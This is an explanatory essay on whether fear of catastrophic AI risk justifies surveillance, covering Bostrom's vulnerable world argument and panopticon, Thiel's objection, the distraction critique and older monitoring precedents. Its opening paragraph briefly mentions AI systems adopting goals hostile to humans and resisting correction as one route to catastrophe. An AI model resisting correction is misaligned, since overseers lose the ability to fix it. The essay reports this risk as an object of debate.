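# AI risk as a justification for surveillance and monitoring

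## The argument, the reply and how to test them

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to the worst outcomes. People could misuse AI systems, for example to design a pathogen, or the systems could adopt goals that clash with human interests and resist correction. The worry entered mainstream politics in 2023, when academics, politicians and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

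Many proposed remedies for AI risk involve monitoring. Governments could track the chips that train AI models, inspect data centres, check the identity of people who use AI, or send auditors into the companies that build it. Some critics argue that fear of catastrophe gives governments a reason to monitor people, enriches the firms that supply the monitoring, and leaves behind systems that nobody switches off. Others reply that a dangerous technology needs monitoring regardless of who profits. The dispute is about what an AI risk narrative can justify. A narrative here means a public account of how AI could cause great harm, told in support of some action. The word does not imply that the account is false.

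### The argument as a chain

Laid out step by step, the critics' case runs like this:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Only monitoring can prevent it.
3. Governments therefore demand monitoring.
4. Vendors, the firms that sell monitoring, identity checks, tracking or audits, lobby for the demand and then supply it.
5. The system outlives its purpose or outgrows it.

Critics say that people who campaign for controls believe AI could cause a catastrophe and only monitoring can prevent one. The critics need not hold either belief themselves, and assert only the part of the argument about governments, vendors and the aftermath. The investor Peter Thiel has made a version of the argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Haldar's blog post *AI doomers will doom us* makes a blunter one by working through what enforcement would require. Inspectors would have to see into every data centre,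 and chip makers would have to build processors that report forbidden training runs. Since a developer could in principle train a dangerous model on ordinary processors, the inspectors would end up policing all computation, and encryption would be one of the first things lost.

Haldar's version depends on each gap in the monitoring becoming the reason for the next measure. Such gaps exist. One reply to the forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* objected that monitoring data centres alone would fail against some training techniques, and that a supposedly privacy-preserving method of inspection was closer to a research project than a finished solution. But a gap leads to more monitoring only if governments refuse to tolerate it, and tax authorities tolerate a good deal of evasion. Whether governments would tolerate gaps in AI monitoring depends on how bad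 a single failure would be, which is the question the argument started from.

The steps are also different kinds of claim. The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is factual, but it is about the future, and there are no past catastrophes to count. The claims that governments demanded monitoring, and that vendors lobbied for it and sold it, are historical, and laws, lobbying records and contracts can settle them. The claim that only monitoring can prevent a catastrophe is partly factual, because it depends on whether safer design, better defences or limits on what companies may build could prevent one instead. It also depends on how much danger people should tolerate to keep their privacy, which is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. The last step combines fact and value too. Anyone with access can find out whether a system still runs and who consults it, but two people who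 agree on those facts may disagree about whether a new use is an abuse or a sensible economy.

### The reply, and two questions that people run together

The shortest reply is that a measure can be necessary even if someone profits from selling it. Smoke alarm manufacturers gain from building codes, but buildings still need alarms because they can catch fire. The profit is a reason to distrust the seller's own evidence and look for evidence from other sources.

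A second reply is that the monitoring would not reach very far. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip rules with the rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. The US government used existing powers to control the factories, and most people outside them noticed nothing. The comparison is a good one, partly because the post acknowledges its weakness, which is that doctors fill out more forms and patients miss prescriptions and face shortages. The rules were aimed at factories but still inconvenienced individuals, though they did not put them under mass surveillance.

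Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether people have used AI risk to justify monitoring. This is a matter of record, and the answer could be yes even if every fear about AI is sound. The second is whether the risk does justify the monitoring. That depends on how large the danger is, whether the measure reduces it, and how much it harms the people being monitored. A critic who proves that AI risk has been used this way has therefore not shown that the measure is wrong, since it could be justified even if the officials who introduced it were cynical. Proving that AI is dangerous is also not enough to defend a particular database, because the database may not reduce the danger.

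### Bootleggers and Baptists

Much of this debate relies on three older ideas. The economist Bruce Yandle published the first while executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but found that industry representatives sometimes feared losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds and lobby for them openly. Bootleggers support them because customers have nowhere else to buy alcohol. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

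In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe. The bootleggers are harder to identify. Yandle's bootleggers sell what the law restricts, so their nearest counterpart is a large AI company whose smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. That would be regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. A vendor of identity checks is different because it sells compliance itself, and gains from any rule that requires its product, whether or not the rule hurts anyone's competitors. Since a single measure can enrich one of these groups and burden the other, "industry wants this" is rarely specific enough to be useful.

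Yandle also argues that such rules last because a regulation is the result of a hard-won political bargain, and the groups that won it will resist reform. He thought these bargains could still collapse, for instance when technology makes the protected business obsolete or when voters learn that a rule harms them more than it helps them. The theory doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about alcohol.

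### Securitisation

The international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in a 1998 book, by which they meant presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates securitisation by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, yet societies accept them as a fact of life, while governments have invoked terrorism since September 2001 to suspend civil rights and run large surveillance programmes.

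In securitisation theory, an issue is securitised when someone with authority names a thing whose survival is at stake and an audience, either the public or an elite, accepts both the threat and the remedy. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only a "securitising move". The distinction matters for AI because warnings are common but acceptance varies from one measure to another.

The original theory of securitisation describes how an issue leaves ordinary politics, whether the threat is real or imaginary. In popular use, the idea often becomes an accusation. A 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, describes securitisation as the state inventing fears that are "mostly bogus" to enlarge its own power. But some scholars want climate change securitised, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, because they think the danger warrants it. Showing that someone has securitised AI therefore helps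 explain how it came to be treated as a security issue, but leaves open whether the threat is real.

### Function creep

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. For example, companies record people's searches and locations so they can sell targeted ads. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that the same records are valuable to military intelligence. According to Mint, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. These uses rely on data that companies already collect, so they don't require a new monitoring system.

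A rule's purpose can also drift even when no data is shared. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a framework that rationed advanced chips and AI models by country, with thresholds set in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Within four months the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved sales of high-end chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, call this objective drift. Officials had never defined the harm the controls were meant to prevent, so the argument for them shifted from security to commerce.

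The episode supports the critics only in part. It bears out their suspicion that a vague purpose makes it easier to add others. But the controls quickly gave way to commercial pressure instead of outlasting their rationale and expanding. "Monitoring never shrinks" is therefore too strong as a general law, and each system has to be judged on its own history.

### Watching people and checking organisations

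Surveillance is the systematic collection of information about people in order to detect or influence what they do. Oversight means checking whether those who build or run a powerful system, usually organisations, meet set duties. A camera network that recognises faces at a protest is surveillance, while President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed a form of oversight by requiring AI developers to report very large training runs to the government. The order's main threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which hardly any private citizen could have come near. Khlaaf and colleagues observed a year later that almost no existing model reached it.

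Monitoring a company differs morally from monitoring an individual because a company has no private life and often holds more power than the people around it, while an individual under watch usually holds less power than the watcher. Oversight of companies may still do harm. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute thresholds favour large firms over small laboratories and public-interest researchers, because large firms can absorb the cost of reporting, secure facilities and evaluators. They add that when a few companies hold the evidence, they influence which risks count.

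The distinction between regulating organisations and monitoring people also does not always hold. A rule requiring cloud providers to know their customers regulates organisations, but they comply by collecting information about people. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot company handles dangerous requests properly may need to read what users typed. In such cases, whose data is collected or read is a better guide to whether a law involves surveillance than whom the law formally regulates.

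### The rival criticism: a distraction from surveillance that already exists

Another group of critics shares this suspicion of AI risk narratives but reaches a quite different conclusion. They think talk of extinction helps AI companies escape regulation and diverts attention from existing harms.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives of 1953. The tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead emphasise a future catastrophe that makes present problems look small and the companies look indispensable. Kayser-Bril notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that in September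 2023 the Commission's president repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. This shows how quickly the framing spread. The claim that companies planned it is conjecture, and Kayser-Bril more or less presents it that way. The present harms listed are discrimination, information pollution and deepfakes, but not surveillance.

Surveillance is the central concern for authors who follow Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, and Shoshana Zuboff, the scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy that extracts and sells data about behaviour. In a 2023 interview with Fast Company, Whittaker dismissed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as a distraction from more pressing threats. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, holds that the extinction thesis works mainly as an ideological distraction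 from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power. El Louadi also claims that AI contributes nothing to its own improvement, which has become harder to defend, but the charge of distraction doesn't depend on that claim. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, illustrates the charge with a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm times and a protester whom facial recognition identifies. O'Sullivan complains that people debate whether a future superintelligence might monitor everyone while systems that already monitor people keep running.

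Khlaaf and colleagues, including Whittaker, make the most concrete case. They argue that policymakers focused so much on the chance that AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon that they neglected its present military use in surveillance and targeting. They cite Lavender and two other systems that drew on personal data in Gaza, and link them to many civilian deaths. They add that the reporting requirement in the 2023 order effectively exempted current military uses.

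Swoboda and colleagues rebuilt the distraction argument premise by premise and found its causal steps unproven. Investment in generative AI rose sharply alongside the warnings, but the release of ChatGPT explains both. The paper's reasoning holds up, though it needed checking because one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not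 consistently fall. In one study the rated impact of those harms dropped by 0.42 points out of ten, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction and the larger follow-up did not reproduce it.

So the simple version of the argument, in which frightened readers forget about bias and misinformation, looks wrong. But legislators and grant-makers may not respond as survey respondents do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the same experiment leaves open how extinction talk affects institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention, which is where Whittaker and O'Sullivan locate the damage.

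The two criticisms predict different outcomes. If risk narratives mainly lead to more monitoring, warnings should be followed by new mandates and, soon after, by vendors. If they mainly shield companies, warnings should produce voluntary pledges and leave existing surveillance alone. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists both effects among the ways extinction talk is said to serve companies: red tape that locks out competitors, and an escape from legal questions about copyright and surveillance. Both could happen at once, with strict rules for hypothetical future systems and few for the products on sale. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* comes close to this view. It links extinction narratives to tighter export controls and also argues that these narratives bolster the industry.

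Anthropic, a company known for its warnings about AI, has also fought over surveillance, which is some evidence against the distraction thesis. In early 2026 it insisted that the US Department of War not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic stood to lose an estimated $200 million in direct contracts, according to Mint.

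### Five questions for any case

General arguments about AI risk and surveillance settle very little, because measures such as a chip register, a passport check and a company audit have so little in common. Asking the same five questions about each measure makes them comparable.

1. What reason did supporters give? A measure may owe its existence to fear of catastrophe, or to fraud, terrorism or trade rivalry, with AI risk added later.
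2. Who is under watch, and what does the system collect? This separates surveillance of people from oversight of organisations, and catches the measures that start as one and become the other.
3. Who gains? Vendors, large AI companies, government agencies and the public can all gain from the same rule, in different amounts.
4. What shows that it works? Evidence from someone other than the seller counts for most, and a measure that fails to reduce the danger has no claim on anyone's privacy, however real the danger is.
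5. What limits it? A narrow legal purpose, an expiry date, a court or a rule on deleting data can each restrain function creep, provided that someone enforces it.

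## Bostrom's case for ubiquitous surveillance and Thiel's objection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest argument that a catastrophic risk could justify watching everybody. AI plays a fairly small part in the argument, mainly as the tool that would do the watching. The real-world danger he examines in most detail is synthetic biology.

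### The urn of inventions

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than good policy.

His main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments could ban nuclear physics, but some of the students they expelled would guess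 the reason. If they also confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. In his optimistic version of this history, the authorities end up with paid informants, constant digital monitoring and execution for possessing the wrong materials.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

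1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have very varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

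Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", roughly the view that such technologies are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He complains that many technology enthusiasts take the friendly world for granted and won't discuss it. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology that anyone could ever invent. Confident dismissals of dangerous technologies have been wrong before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

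### Why surveillance would follow

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Yes, it is the main remedy |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Doubtful, and it could make matters worse |
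| 2b | A great many actors each profit from slight damage that adds up to disaster | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | Seldom, because governments can hold polluters to account afterwards |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that surprises even careful users | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Very little |

He then considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops crimes before they happen, and effective global governance. He favours slowing especially dangerous research and speeding up protective research. But he thinks halting all technological development would mean giving up so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

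Bostrom also argues against relying on better motives. Some black balls might need only one willing user to devastate civilisation, while others might need thousands, and nobody knows in advance which kind will turn up. If each order of magnitude in the number of users needed is about equally likely, halving the number of willing people changes the odds only slightly. Bostrom guesses that it would remove 5% or 10% of the risk from easily used weapons. The threat of punishment doesn't help much either, since the apocalyptic residual consists of people it does not deter.

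That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing requires states to monitor citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance would stop states from attacking one another and from opting out of the policing, which matters because a pathogen released in one country would reach the others. Bostrom writes that a state that refused in those circumstances, even on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent" member of the international community.

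Bostrom claims that ubiquitous surveillance is necessary for a *general* capacity to handle easily used black balls, including ones that nobody has thought of. He accepts that narrower measures can give partial protection against a known danger. His examples are background checks on laboratory staff and a rule that people order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of owning DNA synthesis machines.

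Bostrom's case for watching individuals also depends on which type of vulnerability AI would create. It would apply to an AI system that made mass destruction easy by letting anybody design a pathogen. But he puts a race to build superintelligence, in which developers cut corners on safety to keep their lead, in the same category as the nuclear first strike. Watching ordinary people does almost nothing about a race among a handful of powerful developers. To the extent that AI is dangerous for that reason, his argument supports agreements between governments rather than monitoring the public.

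### The high-tech panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that a guard can see every inmate. In Bostrom's worldwide version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and surroundings. When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and people also monitor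 the officers.

Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. He also sketches milder versions. In one, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view anonymised footage and vote on whether to investigate. In another, only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tags.

Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, the surveillance system could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP. For eight billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure illustrates what would be affordable and isn't based on a costed design. He adds that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime and much of the spending on police, courts and prisons.

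Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears could be too late, because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build and the warning could be as short as hours or days. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how to kill millions with it. He therefore raises the possibility of building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", and quotes a warning that a system of home cameras, even one that officials had used lawfully for many years, would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands.

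Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard. Several independent parties would each have to approve before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. A standby system also has no natural end date. It would guard against inventions nobody has made yet, so the absence of attacks would never show that it was safe to dismantle.

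### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that his analysis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that others can outweigh. He says he has not settled whether either would be desirable all things considered. He warns that despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed everything was on the record might become guarded and conventional. He adds that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

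Bostrom does not recommend the panopticon, but he does more than analyse it, contrary to a common defence of him. He writes that people should view stronger surveillance more favourably than they otherwise would, and that it "might be worth" accepting some extra risk of totalitarianism for protection against easily used weapons. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be satisfactory for one dominant superpower to impose the remedy on everyone else in a dire enough emergency.

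Bostrom says the strength of the reason for ubiquitous surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he gives no probability. Two readers can therefore accept every step of his argument and still disagree completely about what governments should do, if one puts the probability at one in two and the other at one in a thousand.

### Whether anyone could be trusted with it

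Some critics object that cheap vaccines, good masks or stronger immune systems could also protect people from an engineered plague, so surveillance isn't the only answer. Bostrom's defenders reply that a plague which masks could stop would not count as a black ball, since a black ball is a technology that devastates civilisation by default. The reply is correct, but it makes surveillance necessary partly by definition, and the question becomes whether any such technology exists. Timing favours Bostrom's defenders, though, because an attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while vaccines and masks have to reach billions of people.

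Bostrom argues that a state with near-perfect surveillance could prevent mass destruction. A more damaging objection from critics is that such a state wouldn't necessarily do so. States could already end harmful subsidies for farming and fossil fuels, but they mostly don't, because small organised groups benefit from them. A group that controlled a worldwide surveillance system could also treat dissent as a security threat and stay in power indefinitely. In many of the deadliest events in history, states killed or starved people inside their own borders.

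Bostrom's notes offer some support for this objection. He grants that surveillance could in theory increase the total danger. He also imagines a ruler whose centralised AI police could suppress any resistance and whose robots had replaced human workers. Such a ruler could kill a large part of the population without facing revolt or economic collapse. Bostrom treats this as a special case of his category of powerful actors with reasons to destroy. He takes some comfort from the thought that such a secure and rich ruler would also have less reason to kill anyone. That is weak protection, so surveillance meant to address one vulnerability on his list could create another.

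Bostrom has two replies. The first is that the capacity he defends is narrow, covering only acts that nearly everyone condemns. The second is that a careful system begun in calm times might prevent a brutal one that a frightened government would build after an attack. This reply is stronger, because governments do act hastily after attacks. But it assumes that later governments will keep the system careful, and the only safeguard he offers for that is structured transparency.

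The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a different reason to consider totalitarianism dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he points out that the membership of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If repression turns people against humanity, surveillance that becomes repressive will enlarge the group it is meant to catch.

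This is plausible, but Ćirković supports it only with a novel and general scholarship on totalitarian regimes, not with measurements. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens it. If halving the residual removes only 5% or 10% of the risk, doubling it should add a similarly modest amount, so surveillance would have to radicalise people on a very large scale to cancel its benefits. Ćirković presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's framework and accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

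He would rather start by mapping the space of possible technologies, so that researchers could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He says a good mechanic doesn't need to monitor every part of a car, because they know which parts tend to fail. But a map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one. Nielsen tells how the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted in an interview at how simple a crude nuclear bomb could be, but refused to give details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

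Nielsen takes the danger seriously and is extremely reluctant to accept the panopticon, but asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it would stop catastrophes and leave people at least as free as they are today. Nielsen finds it encouraging that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency hold far more information than the East German Stasi did, and seem to have done much less harm to individuals. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Apple cannot arrest anybody, as Nielsen more or less acknowledges, and the NSA works within a state that has courts and elections. The panopticon would combine the technology companies' data with powers of arrest, and a worldwide version would have no outside authority to restrain it. Nielsen more usefully observes that past surveillance systems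 mostly ran with little external oversight, so designers have barely tried the obvious improvements.

### Rare plotters and false alarms

Even an honest government would face a statistical problem, because mass murderers on this scale are so rare. Suppose that one person in 10 million is plotting an attack, which makes 800 plotters among eight billion people. Suppose also that the software flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be remarkably accurate. It catches 792 plotters and misses eight. It also flags about eight million innocent people. The probability that a flagged person is a plotter is

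(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000.

Bostrom predicts that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A government that jailed everyone this detector flagged would jail a hundred times that many. Bostrom also supposes that plotters could be more common than one in a million, and the table includes a higher rate. The last row adds a second, independent check with the same accuracy.

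| Assumption | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million, one check | 792 | 8 | 8 million | about 10,100 |
| 1 in a million, one check | 7,920 | 80 | 8 million | about 1,010 |
| 1 in 10 million, two checks | 784 | 16 | 8,000 | about 10 |

No government could therefore justly punish people because the software flagged them, but the software could still be useful. In Bostrom's design an alarm leads first to a human reviewer, then perhaps to a question over the audio link, and only rarely to an arrest. A second check could greatly reduce false alarms, though by less than the table suggests, because a reviewer looking at the same footage would often make the same mistakes as the software. The workload also depends on how often the software errs. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of people every day and each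 review took 15 minutes, the system would need about 250,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. A rich world could afford to pay them, but they would be watching eight million innocent people a day.

The missed plotters may be the bigger problem. If each plotter can destroy one city, losing eight cities is horrific but far better than losing 800. If one plotter can release a pathogen that kills billions, missing eight is a complete failure. So the panopticon would perform worst against the most extreme dangers, which are also the strongest reason to build it. Bostrom accepts that such cases would demand virtually perfect reliability, but nobody could confirm even the 99% figure in advance, because there are hardly any real plotters to test the software on.

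Monitoring only laboratory workers would put far fewer innocent people under surveillance, and those watched would be the people with access to dangerous equipment. Among 100,000 workers, the same software would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of eight million. But if those workers were no more likely than anyone else to be plotters, a flagged worker would still have only a one in 10,000 chance of being guilty.

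### Thiel's argument

Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He thinks Bostrom's remedy is more dangerous than the risks it addresses. He made this argument in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, and developed it in four lectures in 2025.

Thiel frames his objection in terms of the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, whom he treats as a possible person, ideology or system that seeks to rule the whole world. In two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, such a figure takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly why people submit. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied the explanation. After 1945 campaigners could say "one world or none", and frightened people would accept a government they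 would otherwise refuse. The Antichrist, on this view, comes to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel says that applying Bostrom's effective global policing to AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".

The argument doesn't need the theology. Put in secular terms, it has four steps:

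1. People who are frightened enough will accept powers that they would normally reject.
2. The default remedy for a worldwide danger is a worldwide authority with strong policing.
3. Nobody can escape or check an authority that has no rival, so its power will corrupt it.
4. People should therefore fear the remedy more than the danger, especially as hardly anyone is worried about the remedy.

The step about unchecked power is the strongest in Thiel's argument, and Bostrom largely agrees with it. A dissident can leave East Germany if there is a West Germany to go to. Thiel also worries about tax rates in a state that nobody can leave, a smaller concern that relies on the same reasoning.

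The Cold War counts against the claim that fear leads to world government. Both superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades, and the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads. Most of the scientists who built the first bomb favoured plans for international control of nuclear energy. Yet no world state resulted, and governments agreed to only limited disarmament. Bostrom uses this history to argue that fear produces too little cooperation, and too slowly. Thiel has a partial answer, that anti-communism held back the communist version of a world state. But if so, rivalry between states was stronger than their shared fear, and states are still rivals.

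It is easier to defend the more modest claim that fear may well lead to surveillance by national governments without leading to a world government. Bostrom notes that states' capacity to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster and more steadily than global governance. A worldwide danger also doesn't always require a worldwide police force. Governments dealt with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on particular chemicals, and the proposed AI treaties also fall well short of creating a world state.

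Thiel's conclusion about priorities doesn't follow from his premises. If few people worry about a danger, that may be a reason to study it, but it isn't evidence of how likely or how bad the danger is. People also do worry about a surveillance state. Thiel observes that talk of Armageddon is respectable while talk of the Antichrist sounds mad, but people often discuss totalitarianism without using the word "Antichrist".

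Thiel is also unfair to Bostrom. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel named Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government in order to stop science. Bostrom rejects a general halt to science and argues that policing and governance would make it safe to continue technological development. In the Hoover interview, Thiel also attributed to Bostrom the idea of forcing people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom discusses changing people's motives but concludes that this would offer only very partial protection.

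Thiel doesn't deny that the technologies are dangerous, but he thinks a society without growth would be more dangerous, because people who fight over a fixed amount of wealth become nastier and their governments more authoritarian. He wants a third way between catastrophe and a world state, and says his religious language is meant to make people look for one. In the lectures, he declined to give a formula for finding it. That leaves Bostrom's question unanswered, because Thiel still has to say what would stop a black ball without a panopticon.

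### The Palantir objection

The most common response to Thiel is about his business. *Peter Thiel and the Politics of the Antichrist*, a Catholic critique by Guerra (2026), notes that Palantir's Gotham software has served major security and intelligence agencies for years. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, also has a stake in the identity-checking company Persona. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, from The Nerd Reich, reproduces a June 2025 exchange in which Ross Douthat of the New York Times suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist who used fear of technology to impose order might well use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied that this was "obviously" not what he thought he was doing, according to Reason (2025), and Douthat agreed that it was unlikely.

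The objection shows that Thiel has a conflict of interest and perhaps a blind spot. It doesn't show that he is wrong about world government, because the merit of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Thiel could also defend his position as consistent. He describes the United States as the natural candidate both for the world state and for the power that holds it back, so he might say that strong national intelligence agencies help to prevent a global one. The weakness of this defence is that a later government can inherit the agencies' software, and allied governments can buy it. In the lectures, Thiel counted financial surveillance, tax treaties and sanctions among the features of an "Antichrist-like system". Anyone who fears financial surveillance on those grounds needs to explain why software that combines many kinds of personal data is less of a worry.

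Thiel's interests matter more when he, or people who cite him, extend his argument to ordinary regulation. Fortune (2026) argues that his real target is the regulatory state, including those who want Palantir to explain its algorithms and OpenAI to submit to outside audits, and that he opposed such rules on political and economic grounds long before he gave religious ones. Whatever his motives, his argument doesn't apply to these rules, because it concerns an authority that watches everyone and that nobody can escape. An audit of OpenAI creates no such authority, and requiring Palantir to explain its algorithms would even check surveillance.

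Thiel is also an awkward example for critics who think that surveillance vendors promote fear of AI to sell monitoring. He co-founded Palantir, one such vendor, and made part of his fortune from it, yet he attacks that fear. Joe Lonsdale, another Palantir co-founder, defends Thiel's lectures in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Palantir found its customers in the security and intelligence agencies without relying on belief in an AI catastrophe.

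## Bank reporting, phone records and nuclear inspections as precedents

Monitoring of AI is too new for anyone to know whether it will outlast its purpose. Governments have run other monitoring regimes for decades, with very different results, and official auditors have examined some of them closely. American banks have reported their customers' cash transactions since the early 1970s. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than ten years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material in most of the world's countries.

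### Cash reports and the $10,000 threshold

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require banks to report on their customers. Under a rule from 1972, a bank must file a currency transaction report whenever someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report gives the person's name, address and taxpayer number, and the bank files it even if nothing looks wrong. In 1992 Congress authorised a second kind, the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when it suspects a crime, usually one involving at least $5,000. Casinos and money transmitters have similar duties. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that keeps them in a searchable database.

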